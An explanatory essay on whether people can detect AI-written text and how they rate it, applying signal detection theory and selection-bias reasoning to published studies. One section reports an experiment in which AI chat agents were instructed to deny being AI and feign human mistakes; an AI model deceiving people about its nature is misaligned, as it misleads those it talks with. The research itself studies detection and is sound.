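# Selection effects in human judgments of AI-written text: how detectable it is and how good it is

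## What studies of AI-written text ask people to judge

AI-written text is text produced by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Public debate about it tends to conflate whether people can tell that a machine wrote a text with whether they think the text is good. Someone who calls AI writing obvious and dreadful is making both judgments, but a reader can recognize a text as AI-written and still think it is good.

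Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked the same 286 American adults to judge both how good AI-written passages were and which passages were AI-written. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the other. Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. On the whole, they found GPT-4's passages more intelligent and trustworthy, and agreed with them more. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in every pair and asked which one. Four in five participants got more than half the pairs right.

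In the experiments that Porter and Machery (2024) reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by a person or an AI only 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. They too rated the AI poems higher, including for rhythm and beauty. So readers can prefer AI text even when they can't detect it, as well as when they detect it reliably.

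Opinions about quality and guesses about authorship can influence each other, even when nobody has told the reader who wrote the text. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed people answers to moral dilemmas, some from humans and some from two older OpenAI models, and paid a small bonus for each correct guess about the source. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model's set and 71% for the other's. They had no overall preference for the human answers, but they agreed less with answers they believed were the machine's, whoever had actually written them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a similar link for pictures and poems, where people who like a work tend to think that a human made it.

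### The kinds of study

Most of the evidence on how detectable AI-written text is comes from yes/no tests, in which the reader sees one text at a time and answers "AI" or "human", often on a scale that also records confidence. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human) for news items, and a second slider for whether the item seemed genuine or fake. Separating the two matters because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. The 1,054 participants gave human and machine items nearly the same source scores. But about 98% of the items came from machines, so the result is much stronger evidence of how readers judge AI-written news than of how they judge human-written news.

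A paired test puts two texts side by side and asks which one is AI, as in the second half of the GPT-4 experiment. The reader can compare the texts, and a general tendency to suspect AI gives no advantage, because the reader must label exactly one text in each pair as AI. But the reader must also choose when there is no right answer. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned half of them that detection software would scan the result. Then 251 judges went through 1,999 pairs, choosing each time the piece "written by a human", unaware that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. This result measures which of two AI-assisted texts seemed more human, so it cannot show that anyone told AI from human writing.

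The basic method for answering the second question is the blind quality rating, in which readers judge a text without knowing who or what wrote it. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave volunteers at a public library in the small northern Italian town of Mortara one story by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two that ChatGPT had written in imitation of it. Moravia's story averaged 6.83 out of 10, and ChatGPT's averaged 7.33 and 7.42. With only 18 usable sets of scores, the gap is too small to show that readers prefer the AI stories, but the result does count against the idea that ordinary readers immediately dislike AI fiction. Readers can also be asked to choose blind between two texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared human and AI passages in the manner of thirty known authors, and for 28 of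 the thirty they chose the AI's passage more often on quality.

Labelled-rating studies keep the text the same and change what readers believe about its origin. The experiment in *Know Your Author* (2026) presented short stories as human-written, as AI-written or with no label. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a design in which one group of readers saw a GPT-4 text falsely attributed to the French writer Raymond Queneau. Such designs measure the effect of the label, not the merit of the text or anyone's ability to recognise AI writing.

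All of these situations are artificial, since people don't normally answer a questionnaire after reading something, so some researchers look at what readers do unprompted. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 occasions on which editors of the English Wikipedia had marked a page as containing AI-generated text, about half of them with a stated reason, and compared those reasons with survey answers from students in Vermont. The students took neutrality and a lack of emotion as signs of AI, while the Wikipedia editors took enthusiasm and a promotional tone as signs of it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 low-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4% of them voiced a suspicion of AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. Such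 evidence is more realistic than laboratory judgments, but neither study could establish which of the suspected texts a machine had written.

### Four possible outcomes

When there is an answer key, every yes/no judgment falls into one of four cells. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) report counts for all four in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They took six real posts from before 2020, had two AI models revise them under various instructions, and asked 214 people whether a human had written each post without AI. The table excludes "don't know" answers.

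| | Reader answers "AI" | Reader answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI-altered post | Hit: 276 | Miss: 275 |
| Human-written post | False alarm: 48 | Correct rejection: 144 |

The hit rate is the share of AI texts that readers call AI, here 276 out of 551, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that readers call AI, here 48 out of 192, or 25%. Overall accuracy is 56.5%, and Joos and colleagues conclude that readers could barely detect the alteration. Readers answered "AI" twice as often for the altered posts as for the untouched ones, so they noticed some difference, but when in doubt they assumed a human author. A single accuracy figure combines how well readers separate the two kinds of text (sensitivity) with how much evidence they want before answering "AI" (response bias). The same readers had rated trustworthiness before anyone mentioned AI, and their ratings of altered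 and untouched posts differed by less than 0.02 points on a five-point scale.

### Early results near chance, and a wide spread since

The first large experiments suggested that people could not tell AI-written text from human text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers five stories, news articles or recipes each. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the human texts were mixed with texts from OpenAI's GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time with its successor, GPT-3. Those in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" two thirds of the time, although half the texts were machine-written, and three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments with 4,600 people on self-descriptions of the kind found in job, dating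 and home-rental profiles. Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%, and paying for correct answers or giving immediate feedback changed it little. Participants agreed with one another more than chance would allow and often relied on the same misleading cues, as Hancock also noted in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023). They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, for example, when mistakes in these profiles pointed to a human writer. A simple rule, which labelled a profile AI if at least a third of a separate group of readers had found it nonsensical or repetitive, was right 58.8% of the time.

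Later results vary widely. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, and concluded that people are generally unreliable detectors. For text, however, accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two expert poets. Ramos counts only two of 24 text results as clearly above chance, but that count depends on margins of error calculated from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. With two raters, even a perfect score has a margin of error that extends down to about 34%. The review therefore doesn't count two admissions raters as clearly above chance, although they identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters did well at spotting AI-written answers to an online survey, and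 suggests this was because the respondents who used AI probably made little effort to hide it.

### Where selection enters

An average of these results would not mean much, because the studies differ in both their readers and their texts. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases someone observes are not a fair sample of the cases they want to know about. The Wikipedia flags have this problem because they fill only the left-hand column of the four-cell table, with hits and false alarms mixed together. The right-hand column is empty, since nobody counted the AI-written pages that editors read but did not flag. The flags are also not a fair sample of editors, because three of the 797 people who placed them account for about 70% of the total.

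Selection can act at every stage from the writing of a text to a reader's reported opinion of it, starting with the choice of texts to represent AI and human writing. In the LinkedIn experiment, readers recognised 48.9% of the posts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had altered but only 37.2% of those from Gemma 3, a small model from Google. An instruction simply to "refine" a post also left fewer traces than an instruction to add a new idea. A researcher who picks one model and one prompt therefore determines part of the result before anyone reads the texts. The choice of human texts matters too. Aharoni and colleagues compared the best-rated answers from a pool of 68 students with GPT-4's first attempt at each question.

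What gets published then determines how much AI text readers can encounter. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gathers earlier estimates, all of which depend on detection software: roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles, and about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. Clark and colleagues used an even split of human and AI text. Accuracy and suspicion measured with one mixture may not carry over to another.

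How a study recruits its readers also matters. Farrell's volunteers answered a notice in their library or local newspaper, and some of them knew the researcher. One volunteer, who taught French at a university and regularly checked students' work for unauthorised AI use, identified both ChatGPT stories without prompting. A study that recruited twenty people like her would have reached a different conclusion about detection.

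Unless warned, most readers don't suspect that a machine wrote what they are reading. When participants in the GPT-4 experiment were asked, after rating the moral passages, who they thought had written them, only seven of the 286 suggested a machine. A warning can change this a great deal. In one small experiment that Ramos reviews, with 21 women in text conversations, those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for those who did not. Related questions include how readily readers answer "AI", how labelling a text affects its ratings, and whether readers' unstated guesses about authorship affect ratings that were meant to be blind.

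In an experiment, the researcher knows which texts AI wrote. Outside experiments, people seldom check texts they didn't already suspect, and often don't check the ones they did, so their accuracy is hard to estimate. Some of Dibia's reviewers also seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, which no check could confirm or refute.

The remaining evidence is what people remember and report. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reasonably assumes that most people have never taken a rigorous test of their ability to recognise AI text. Their confidence must therefore have another source, and they can remember the AI texts they caught but not the ones they missed. The reports that researchers collect are also selected. Dibia collected the reviews that Amazon ranks as most helpful and deliberately drew extra one-star reviews, so the sample represents the most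 visible criticism, not the typical reader. Half of the critical reviews of the book that drew the most suspicion said that an AI had written it, but the book's average rating was 4.1 stars.

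## Separating the ability to detect AI text from the readiness to call text AI

A measure of detection has to account for both hits (AI text correctly called AI) and false alarms (human text wrongly called AI). A teacher who called every essay AI-written would catch every AI-written essay, and one who never suspected anybody would never accuse an honest student, but neither could tell the two kinds of essay apart. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work in the 1950s on signals in noisy communication channels, is the standard way to consider hits and false alarms together. David Green and John Swets described its use in psychology in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman's *Detection Theory* (1991) is a guide to the calculations.

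Stanislaw and Todorov recount in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that bias was part of the reason, because some radiologists wanted more evidence than others before they reported disease. Two readers who disagree about whether a text is AI-written may also differ in how much evidence they want before they call it AI.

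### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a single number can represent how AI-like a text seems to a reader. Human texts vary on this scale, since people also write smooth prose full of stock phrases, and AI texts vary too, so each kind has its own distribution. If the reader can tell them apart at all, the AI distribution sits higher, but the two overlap. The reader picks a threshold and answers "AI" for every text above it.

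The hit rate, H, is the share of the AI distribution above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the human distribution above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. A reader can catch more AI texts without accusing more human writers only if the distributions overlap less.

In the simplest version of the theory, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Take their standard deviation as the unit, and put the average human text at zero and the average AI text at d′. The function z turns a share into a position: z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the threshold is at t, a share F of human texts lies above it, which means that t = −z(F). A share H of AI texts lies above the same point, which means that d′ − t = z(H). Adding the two equations gives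 sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias, c, is the distance from the threshold to the neutral point halfway between the two averages, where the curves cross. Subtracting d′/2 from t gives:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, the reader mistakes AI texts for human ones at the same rate as they mistake human texts for AI ones. A negative c means the reader leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means they lean towards "human".

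The table applies these formulas to two imaginary readers, A and B, and to two experiments described earlier: the one with altered LinkedIn posts and the GPT-3 part of the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| Reader B | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.50 | 67% |
| LinkedIn readers | 50% | 25% | 0.68 | +0.34 | 63% |
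| Readers of GPT-3 texts | about 33% | about 33% | about 0 | about +0.43 | 50% |

Readers A and B are equally good at telling the texts apart and are right equally often, but they make different mistakes. A would wrongly accuse the writers of 50 out of 100 human essays and miss 16 out of 100 AI essays, while B would accuse 16 and miss 50. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on what share of the essays are AI-written.

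The LinkedIn readers also did better than their overall accuracy of 56.5% suggests. About three quarters of the posts they judged were AI-altered, so their tendency to answer "human" made many of their answers wrong. With equal numbers of human and AI-altered posts, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given an accuracy of 63%. The readers of GPT-3 texts also tended to answer "human", but they had no measurable sensitivity, so a different threshold would not have helped.

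### The ROC curve

Each threshold produces a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Readers A and B are at two points on the same curve. A reader with no sensitivity stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text seems more AI-like to the reader than a randomly chosen human text. An area of 0.5 means the reader cannot tell the two apart, 1 means perfect separation, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an area of 0.76. Researchers can estimate the curve by asking for confidence ratings, because each boundary between adjacent ratings acts as a separate threshold. A six-point scale gives five points on the curve.

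Answers and confidence ratings can give very different estimates of how well a judge detects AI text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which four commercial language models judged short German chat messages, some written by students and some by two of the models themselves, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Whatever the prompt, no model called more than 16% of the AI messages AI, so by hit rate alone all four seemed almost unable to detect them. But the confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 gave areas under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its ratings separated the messages fairly well even though it almost always answered "human". The ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave areas of 0.20 to 0.34, so they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. In a separate experiment with these messages, the area for human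 participants was 0.82.

### Perfect scores

d′ has no finite value when a reader catches every AI text or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often in experiments on AI text, where each person may judge only a handful of passages. A perfect score on ten texts is much more likely to reflect some ability plus luck than infinite ability.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two common corrections for rates of 0 or 1. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four cells of the results table, whether or not any of them is empty. The other rule replaces only rates of 0, with 1/(2N), and rates of 1, with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of texts used to calculate the rate. If a reader catches all ten AI texts and wrongly suspects two of ten human texts, the log-linear rule gives hit and false-alarm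 rates of 10.5/11 and 2.5/11, and a d′ of 2.44. The replacement rule gives a d′ of 2.49.

These are close, but they can differ more for readers with extreme thresholds. Hautus simulated experiments with between 20 and 400 trials, running each combination of settings 10,000 times. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the replacement rule could err in either direction. When the true d′ was 1 and the simulated reader was suspicious enough to have a 95% false-alarm rate, the replacement rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56 in experiments with 100 trials.

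### Why yes/no and paired accuracy are not comparable

In a yes/no test, an unbiased reader's threshold is halfway between the two averages, d′/2 from each. The reader's expected accuracy is the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/2, which is 69% when d′ is 1.

A reader in a paired test chooses whichever text seems more AI-like. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2 because their variances add. Expected accuracy is therefore the share of the standard normal distribution below d′/√2, or 76% when d′ is 1. This accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve.

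| d′ | Yes/no test, no bias | Yes/no test, c = ±0.5 | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 67% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 98% |

An experiment that reports 67% and one that reports 76% may have tested equally able readers on equally difficult texts. The real gap could be larger, because paired tests usually match the two texts by topic, and a reader who sees two answers to the same question doesn't have to guess how a person would normally write about it.

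### Accuracy below chance

On an even mix of texts, accuracy is ½ + (H − F)/2, where H is the share of AI texts that readers call AI and F is the share of human texts they call AI. Accuracy can fall below 50% only if F exceeds H. A biased threshold cannot cause this because, as Laubrock points out, it shifts the standard for all texts alike. If AI texts seem more AI-like on average than human texts, more of them will lie above any threshold. (On an uneven mix, a badly placed threshold can push a capable reader below 50%.) Negative sensitivity on a large sample therefore suggests that readers noticed real differences but mistook signs of human writing for signs of AI, and vice versa. Stanislaw and Todorov mention two other possible causes, sampling error and people giving the opposite answer from the one they intended.

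The best-known example is the 46.6% accuracy reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery chose ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and took five poems by each, avoiding the poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five it produced for each poet. Each of 1,634 participants judged ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations.

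If readers had no overall bias, 46.6% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17. The effect is small, since a reader who reversed every answer would still have been right only 53.4% of the time. But it is very unlikely to be sampling error, because there were 16,340 judgments and the effect remained when the researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between individual poems. The five poems that readers least often called human were all by human poets, and four of the five they most often called human were by ChatGPT. As the journalist Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, readers could tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent but misjudged which kind came from a machine, so "indistinguishable" is not quite the right word.

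Participants' comments give some idea of why. Participants used variations of "doesn't make sense" in 144 explanations about human poems and only 29 about AI poems. Rhyme may also have misled them. There was weak evidence that they took rhyme as a sign of a human author, and 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. Ninety percent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience did no better. More confident participants were slightly more likely to be wrong.

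In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and each of the five AI poems scored higher than all five human poems. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems had no clear advantage. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems more because those poems were easier to understand, and then took their own enjoyment as a sign of human authorship because they expected machine poetry to be bad. Consistent with this, once the researchers accounted for readers' ratings, AI poems were no longer more likely than human poems to be judged human.

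Read proposes the reverse, that people first decide from the style which text is human and then prefer it because of that. This probably happens to some extent, but it can't easily explain the whole preference for the AI poems. The researchers told about a third of the raters that every poem was human and another third that every poem was AI, so only the remaining third could have been guessing who wrote them. If guessing produced the entire one-point gap, that third would have had to prefer the AI poems by about three points on a seven-point scale.

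The ratings show what people who seldom read poetry enjoyed, not whether the poems are good by a critic's standards. They are therefore compatible with the verdict of the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replied to the experiments in a paper called *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in a paired test

A low d′ can mean that the texts hardly differ or that readers fail to use the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They used answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about something such as a lie or a misunderstanding and then explain what a character was thinking. Judges saw a pair of answers, one from a human and one from a GPT model. The researchers kept only correct answers, so judges could not identify the author from a mistake about the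 story. Half the judges had to pick out the AI answer and half the human answer. About 1,900 people each judged one GPT-4 pair, and another 1,900 each judged one GPT-5 pair. The GPT models also served as judges.

| Judge | AI answers written by | d′ when asked for the AI answer | d′ when asked for the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
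| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to pick out than GPT-4's, although the answers still differed from human ones. A simple statistical model that used twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, identified the human answer 92.5% of the time, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. Greater length had been the clearest sign of a GPT-4 answer, but GPT-5's answers were no longer much longer than people's. Their clearest signs were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many readers still relied on length. Frequent chatbot users made better use of the newer signs, but only when the task was to find the AI answer.

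GPT-4's score of −1.11 shows why a negative d′ should be interpreted cautiously. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked for the AI answer or the human one, which was usually correct in the first case and wrong in the second. The scores may reflect an error about how people write, but a habit of picking the longer answer regardless of the question would produce the same scores.

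When a pair contains one human and one AI answer, asking which is human is logically the same as asking which is AI, because identifying one identifies the other. Yet for GPT-5's answers, people's sensitivity (d′) was 0.77 with one question and 0.27 with the other. Sensitivity evidently depends on what the question leads readers to look for, as well as on the readers and the texts.

These d′ values are not on the same scale as those from a yes/no test. Zhao and colleagues calculated z(H) − z(F) by treating "first" as the positive answer, but didn't divide by √2 to convert to the yes/no scale, which makes the values about 40% too large. They also computed d′ separately for each pair of texts, with only four judgments behind each rate, which pushes the values down. After Hautus's correction, even four correct answers out of four count as 90%, so d′ can never exceed 2.56. GPT-5's scores as a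 judge are close to that ceiling. Their c measures a preference for the first or second answer, not a lean towards "AI". Comparisons within the experiment are still informative, but its 1.36 can't be compared directly with the LinkedIn readers' 0.68.

### What happens to "not sure"

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 participants into teams of three for ten minutes of live text chat about a survival exercise, a dilemma about a self-driving car or the plot of a film. Some teams included one or two AI agents instructed to write casually, make small mistakes and deny being AI. Participants did not know about the AI agents beforehand. After the discussion, they marked each teammate as "human", "AI" or "not sure".

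People judged AI teammates 685 times, answering "AI" 217 times, "human" 358 times and "not sure" 110 times. They judged human teammates 887 times, answering "AI" 245 times, "human" 495 times and "not sure" 147 times. The researchers calculate a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257) and conclude that people did no better than chance.

They also write that they excluded the "not sure" answers, but their hit rate of 31.7% is 217 divided by all 685 judgments. In effect, they counted "not sure" as a failure to say "AI". The choice turns out to matter very little for sensitivity and a great deal for bias:

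| Treatment of "not sure" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not "AI" | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | +0.54 |
| Left out completely | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 | +0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 | +0.10 |

Sensitivity hardly changes because participants were unsure about AI teammates (16.1%) about as often as they were about human ones (16.6%). Still, unsure participants might have had some idea of the right answer. If they had been forced to guess, d′ would have been 0.54 with every guess right and −0.33 with every guess wrong. Only a forced choice or a confidence rating could narrow that range.

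A middle answer made sensitivity much harder to estimate in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*. Human raters could call a text a mixture of human and AI writing, and they did so for 12 of 30 purely human texts and 17 of 30 purely AI texts. They called 13 of the remaining 18 human texts AI, but only 3 of the remaining 13 AI texts, which gives a d′ of −1.3. Counting all the middle answers as correct gives +0.6, and counting them all as wrong gives −2.2, so the data don't show whether the raters' sensitivity was positive or negative.

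Yan and colleagues call the bias in their experiment slight because they measure it with β, the height of the AI curve at the threshold divided by the height of the human curve. A β of 1 means no bias, and theirs is 1.065. But β equals e raised to the power c × d′, so when d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 wherever the threshold is. Stanislaw and Todorov give this dependence on d′ as one reason to prefer c. Participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment answered "AI" in only 29% of cases, and the reported rates give a c of +0.54, a slightly stronger lean towards "human" than reader B's.

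As with GPT-5's answers, the chats contained information that people didn't use. A statistical model of wording and timing identified the AI member in 95% of the teams with two humans and one AI, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. People also misread one useful sign. They tended to see chatty language as human, but the AI agents, which were instructed to sound casual, were chattier than the humans.

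Yan and colleagues also calculate a separate d′ for each participant and conclude from the low average that everyone was poor at the task. Two judgments per person are too few to support this conclusion. For someone who judged one AI and one human teammate, the log-linear correction allows only three scores (−1.35, 0 and +1.35), so an expert and a lucky guesser would both get the top one.

### When d′ misleads

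The claim that d′ is independent of bias depends on the two distributions being normal and equally wide. A yes/no test gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which isn't enough to check this, but confidence ratings can show whether the widths differ.

There are good reasons to think that AI and human texts often differ in how much they vary. An experimenter may generate every AI text with one model and one prompt, but collect human texts from dozens of writers. Suppose that AI texts vary half as much as human texts in how AI-like they seem, and that the averages are one human standard deviation apart. A reader who calls a text AI whenever it seems more AI-like than the average human text would correctly label 98% of AI texts and mislabel 50% of human texts, for a d′ of 2. If the same reader raised the threshold to the AI average, those rates would fall to 50% and 16%, and d′ would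 fall to 1. The reader would appear to have lost half their ability to detect AI text after only becoming more cautious.

Pooling different readers' answers also distorts d′. Suppose two readers each have a d′ of 1, but one is very suspicious (c = −1) and the other very trusting (c = +1). The first has 93% hits and 69% false alarms, and the second has 31% and 7%. Their combined rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of only 0.62. Pooling can also hide differences in sensitivity, because readers who interpret the signs correctly and readers who interpret them backwards cancel each other out. Both problems could have affected the teamwork experiment, though mixed thresholds alone could not have reduced a high sensitivity to 0.12.

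AI texts can differ as much as readers do. Reader B's 50% hits and 16% false alarms might come from a set of AI texts that are all moderately recognisable, or from a set in which half are no different from human writing and the other half stand out by two standard deviations. In the second case, with the same threshold, the reader would catch 16% of the texts that resemble human writing and 84% of those that stand out, or 50% overall. The calculated d′ would again be 1, although the reader's true sensitivity would be 0 for half of the AI texts and 2 for the rest.

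## Why readers count only the AI text they noticed

People seldom find out whether a machine wrote the articles, emails and reviews they read. So they judge how easy AI text is to recognise, and how good it is, mainly from the AI text they noticed.

This mistake is usually called the toupee fallacy. Someone who says that all toupees look fake, because they have never noticed a convincing one, overlooks that a convincing toupee passes for real hair. RationalWiki's entry *Toupée fallacy* classes the error as a type of selection bias and traces the name to at least 2006, when the podcast *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* mentioned it. InnerDrive's *AI, the Toupee Fallacy and the 88% Problem*, a post on an education blog, applies it to AI: because people easily spot the obvious examples, they become overconfident about spotting the rest. The essay *a thoughtful defense of ai writing* similarly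 argues that readers notice AI writing only when someone has done it lazily.

### The argument step by step

Few texts are labeled as AI-written, so readers usually have only their own suspicion to tell them that a machine was involved. Amazon, for example, has required publishers to disclose AI-generated content to the company since September 2023, but Dibia notes that it did not show these disclosures to shoppers.

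When readers don't suspect an AI text, they take it for human writing. This mistake feels the same as correctly recognising a human text, so even a reader who makes it hundreds of times has no memory of doing so. If the missed texts are good, they also improve the reader's opinion of human writing.

Readers also rarely find out when they have wrongly suspected a text of being AI-written. A reader who suspects a text often stops reading it, and the writer never hears about the suspicion. Even if the writer denies using AI, the reader may not believe it, because a writer who had used AI might deny it too. The reader therefore remembers the text as another example of AI writing.

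So readers can't learn their hit rate from experience. They may know roughly how many texts they have called AI, but the hit rate also depends on how many AI texts they missed. Someone who catches 95% of AI texts and someone who catches 5% will both remember catching some and won't remember missing any. Readers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are good at detecting AI text, though this doesn't prove that they are bad at it.

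The claim that noticed AI text is worse than AI text as a whole also assumes that clumsy AI text is easier to notice than polished AI text. That is plausible but not always true. Participants in the GPT-4 experiment usually identified the AI's moral passages, even though they had generally rated them more highly. The expert readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) often treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI. Readers who recognise AI text by its polish would remember a better-than-average sample.

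### A worked example

Suppose a reader reads 1,000 texts, of which 400 are AI-written. A hundred of the AI texts are clumsy and deserve 3 out of 10 for quality, and the other 300 are polished and deserve 7. The reader notices most of the clumsy ones and very few of the polished ones, and wrongly suspects that 30 human texts are AI-written.

| | Texts | Reader suspects AI | Reader assumes human |
|---|---|---|---|
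| Clumsy AI text (quality 3) | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Polished AI text (quality 7) | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Human text | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

The reader catches 95 of the 400 AI texts, a hit rate of 24%. Of the 125 texts they suspect, 95 are AI-written, a precision of 76%. If they could check every suspicion, they might reasonably feel that they were good at spotting AI text. But more than a third of the texts they take for human writing are also AI-written. They would guess that AI wrote about one text in eight, when the true share is two in five.

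The reader's opinion of AI writing would be just as far off. The 400 AI texts have an average quality of 6.0, but the 95 that the reader noticed average only 3.6, while the 305 they missed average 6.7.

Also, the reader can only spot clumsy AI text. They suspect polished AI text and human text at the same 5% rate, so they can't tell the two apart.

Misclassified texts also distort the comparison with human writing. Suppose the human texts also average 6.0, but the 30 mistaken for AI text are clumsy and average 3. The texts the reader believes are AI-written then average 3.5, and those they believe are human average 6.4. The reader sees a gap of almost three points between AI and human writing, even though the actual averages are equal.

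Better AI models might not correct this impression. Suppose only 40 of the 400 AI texts are now clumsy, and the reader still catches 80% of clumsy AI texts and 5% of polished ones. The average quality of AI text rises to 6.6. The reader now catches 50 AI texts instead of 95, and 32 of those 50 are clumsy. To the reader, AI text seems to have become rarer and to still be mostly bad, although there is as much of it as before and 90% of it is polished.

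### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure how well a test detects a disease. Confirming who has the disease may take an expensive or invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, and doctors are more likely to order it for patients who tested positive. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy only from patients who had the procedure, the result is distorted. This error is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published an early correction for it in 1983.

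Suppose the reader in the example can reliably establish authorship but checks only the 125 texts they suspect. The check shows that 95 are AI-written and 30 are human-written. The reader suspected all 95 of the known AI texts, so their apparent hit rate is 100%. Any reader who checked only suspected texts and caught at least one AI text would get the same rate. The apparent false-alarm rate is also 100%, because the reader suspected all 30 of the known human texts, but few people would think to calculate it.

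Precision, however, comes out right. Todd Alonzo, who reviewed verification bias in the statistics journal *REVSTAT*, gives an example in which 47% of patients with a positive result had the disease, whether he used all the patients or only the verified ones. Precision depends only on the cases that tested positive, so leaving the others unchecked can't distort it. To get from precision to the hit rate, though, one also needs to know how much AI text there is among the texts nobody suspected:

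hit rate = (S × P) / (S × P + U × M)

Here S is the share of texts the reader suspects, P is precision, U is the share the reader does not suspect, and M is the share of unsuspected texts that are AI-written. In the example, the formula gives (0.125 × 0.76) / (0.125 × 0.76 + 0.875 × 0.349), or 24%. A reader who checks only suspected texts learns nothing about M, and treating M as zero produces the false 100%.

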